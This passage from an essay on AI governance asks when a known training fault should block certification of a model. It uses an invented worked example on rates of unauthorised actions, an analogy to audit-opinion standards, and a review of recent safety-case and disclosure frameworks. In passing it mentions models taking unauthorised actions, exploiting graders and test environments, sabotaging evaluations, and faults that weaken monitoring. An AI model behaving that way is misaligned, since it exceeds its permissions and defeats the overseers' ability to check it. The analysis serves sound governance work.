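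The effect under full re-collection is not identified, because some of the prompts came from users who were reacting to earlier versions of the model. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity the two replay figures are exact.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every reasonable specification, counting only replay | Certify | Both 0.2 and 0.6 are below 1 |
| Every reasonable specification, counting recollection too | Don't certify | The effect under recollection could exceed 1 |
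| Average over clean reruns | No verdict yet | Neither figure comes from clean reruns |
| Worst-case bound | Don't certify | The clean rate could be anywhere down to 0%, so the rise could be up to 3 points |
| Present behaviour only | Certify if the limit for release is safely above 3% | The certificate makes no claim about the fault |

Under the strictest rule, certification depends on whether re-collecting the data counts as a reasonable specification. Excluding it is hard to justify because it describes the model the developer would actually have had. A developer who does exclude it can still certify that replaying the recorded data gives a rise of at most 0.6 points, but would have to state that the claim doesn't cover changes in later data.

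Averaging 0.2 and 0.6 to get 0.4 would not satisfy the rule about clean reruns, because the two figures measure different things. The developer would need new training runs with the faulty reward and with the repaired one. If the true average rise were 0.6 points and the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the developer would need about 77 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that the average rise was below 1 point. Unless the developer could recreate the users' reactions, these runs would have to use the recorded prompts, so they would still measure a narrower effect than collecting all the data again would.

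The worst-case verdict would change if the model took unauthorised actions in only 0.8% of tests. With 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the fault's effect would be just under 1 point after allowing for sampling error, and the developer could ignore the disagreement between the replays. At 3%, the developer would need an extra assumption. For example, if the rate was 2.3% just before the affected stage and clean training would not have lowered it, the fault added at most 0.7 points. But developers often include training meant to reduce unauthorised actions, so clean training might well have lowered the rate.

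The case for refusing a causal certificate here seems strong. Both replay figures are reassuring, but they leave out the part of the effect that nobody can identify, and no defensible bound puts the total below 1 point. The company would still have to decide whether to release the model.

### Stakes and reversibility

The release decision depends on how much harm a wrong choice would do. Suppose a delay causes a loss of 1 unit. If the fault's effect exceeds the limit, releasing the model causes a loss of 2 units when the company can withdraw it within days, and 50 when it can't. If the chance of exceeding the limit is p, the expected loss from release is 2p or 50p. Release therefore has a lower expected loss than delay when p is below 50% if the model can be withdrawn within days, and below 2% if it can't.

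The developer doesn't know p because the effect is not identified. Suppose informed people put p anywhere from 0% to 30%. That whole range is below 50%, so a reversible release makes sense whichever estimate is right. But the range includes values on both sides of 2%, so whether to make an irreversible release depends on the true value of p, which nobody can determine. An unanswerable comparison is a good reason to block a release when the decision depends on the answer and a mistake would be hard to undo.

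A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of parameters it has published. Even a model on the company's servers may have lasting effects if its outputs enter the training data for later models, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Someone must also notice a problem before the company can withdraw the model, so a fault that weakens monitoring makes a release harder to reverse than it appears. In each of these cases, certifiers should assume the greater harm of a release that is hard to reverse.

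Requirements can differ by stage of use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in isolated environments, internal use, and external deployment) and a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. A developer could then allow the model in the worked case into isolated research based on its present behaviour, but require a bound on the fault's effect before releasing it to the public. Different behaviours may also need different limits, since a one-point rise in unauthorised actions could do serious damage across millions of uses, while the same rise in mentions of goblins would annoy some users.

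### The financial auditor's choice

Financial auditors have long had to report on accounts when some of the evidence is missing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* requires an auditor to modify the usual clean opinion if the accounts contain a material misstatement, or if there is not enough evidence to conclude that they don't. The form of the modified opinion depends on how widely the actual or possible misstatements affect the accounts.

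| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items in the accounts, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to a reader's understanding. A qualified opinion based on missing evidence approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of a matter that the auditor describes. In a disclaimer, the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why the evidence was insufficient. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish regulator IAASA, keeps the same distinction for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

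A qualified opinion would suit a training fault whose possible effects are contained. For example, if a faulty grader could have affected only one kind of office task, an auditor might approve the model's safety assessment except for the possible effects on that task. If the fault might have changed the written reasoning that supports many of the safety claims, its possible effects would be pervasive, and a disclaimer would be more appropriate. Under the auditing standard, the auditor judges which of these applies. Since narrow faults can have broad effects on a model, an AI auditor would need positive evidence before calling a fault contained.

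The standard also covers why evidence is missing. An auditor who can't perform one procedure may still give a clean opinion if another procedure yields enough evidence, much as a developer without clean reruns may be able to rely on a bound. If a company's management imposes the limitation, the auditor must ask it to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to raise the matter with those who oversee management and look for alternative procedures. If the evidence is still insufficient and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

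Redwood Research had no such powers when it reviewed OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI edited its post to answer the most important questions, but left out the scale of its training because it is commercially sensitive. An outsider would need to know that scale to judge whether a weak effect on each episode could add up to a large one. An auditor working under rules like those in accounting would have to ask for it, and would have to qualify or disclaim the opinion if the company refused and too little evidence remained.

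One provision covers extremely rare cases in which the auditor has enough evidence on each separate uncertainty, but the uncertainties may interact in ways that make it impossible to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The auditor must then disclaim an opinion. An AI auditor could face a similar case if a company had separately bounded the effects of a reward fault, a set of wrong labels and a filter that had access to the model's reasoning, but had no evidence of their combined effect.

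The closest accounting equivalent of an indeterminate counterfactual, though not an exact one, may be a choice between accounting policies. Two companies can use different permitted policies and report different figures without either being wrong. The standard treats a policy choice as a possible misstatement if the policy is inconsistent with the company's reporting framework, or if the company applies it inconsistently between periods or to similar transactions. An AI standard could likewise require developers to name the specification they used, explain it and apply it consistently to similar faults. A developer could not then use deletion for one fault and correction for a similar one simply because each gave the smaller effect.

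The analogy is also limited because a disclaimer warns readers of the accounts but doesn't by itself stop the company from trading. For an AI model, a regulator or the developer's own rules would have to determine whether a disclaimer also prevents release.

### What AI frameworks say about known training faults

Safety cases seem the most natural place for a rule about known faults. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries. If a safety case relied on a model's written reasoning, a fault in how that reasoning was trained would weaken one of the case's premises, and the developer would have to repair the premise or find another argument. The definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty about a fault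 is acceptable.

An earlier set of safety-case sketches by Anthropic starts from a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it has dangerous capabilities or would sabotage its own evaluations. After a known training fault, developers may also not know what the fault changed, even if they are confident about what the model does now.

The most relevant recent proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Several of its guidelines would help prevent the faults discussed here or preserve evidence about them. According to The Indian Express' *How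 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include manually reviewing training datasets, adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, keeping automated graders from seeing models' reasoning, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

Protected transcripts would help a developer who needs to replay training or re-score episodes, but they can't settle an effect that is not identified.

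thezvi's summary of the same guidelines lists analysis of earlier runs, the ability to return to an earlier state, approval by senior leaders, a complete account of remaining risks, and investigation of root causes after misalignment incidents. A developer could use any of these to deal with a known fault. None of them, as listed, sets a limit on the fault's effect or explains what to do when different methods give different answers. thezvi considers the guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

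By November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its account describes a point at which reviewers can stop a model, but does not specifically address a model whose training is already known to have gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California's law on frontier AI and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. A known training fault would presumably matter under the framework if it contributed to one of those risks, but OpenAI would still have to decide how to treat a fault whose effect it couldn't determine.

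Disclosure rules are also at an early stage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 for reporting unintended behaviour by its models, sometimes before it has finished investigating. OpenAI noted that the industry had no common standards for such disclosures. Because the framework covers observed behaviour, a reward fault with no visible consequences might never be reported under it, although such a fault can be the hardest to certify as harmless.

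None of these frameworks or proposals appears to state when a known training fault should prevent certification, or which comparison a developer must make to show that the fault's effect is small. The auditing standards have rules for missing evidence, but they apply to financial statements. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI safety by early 2027, which could take up the question.
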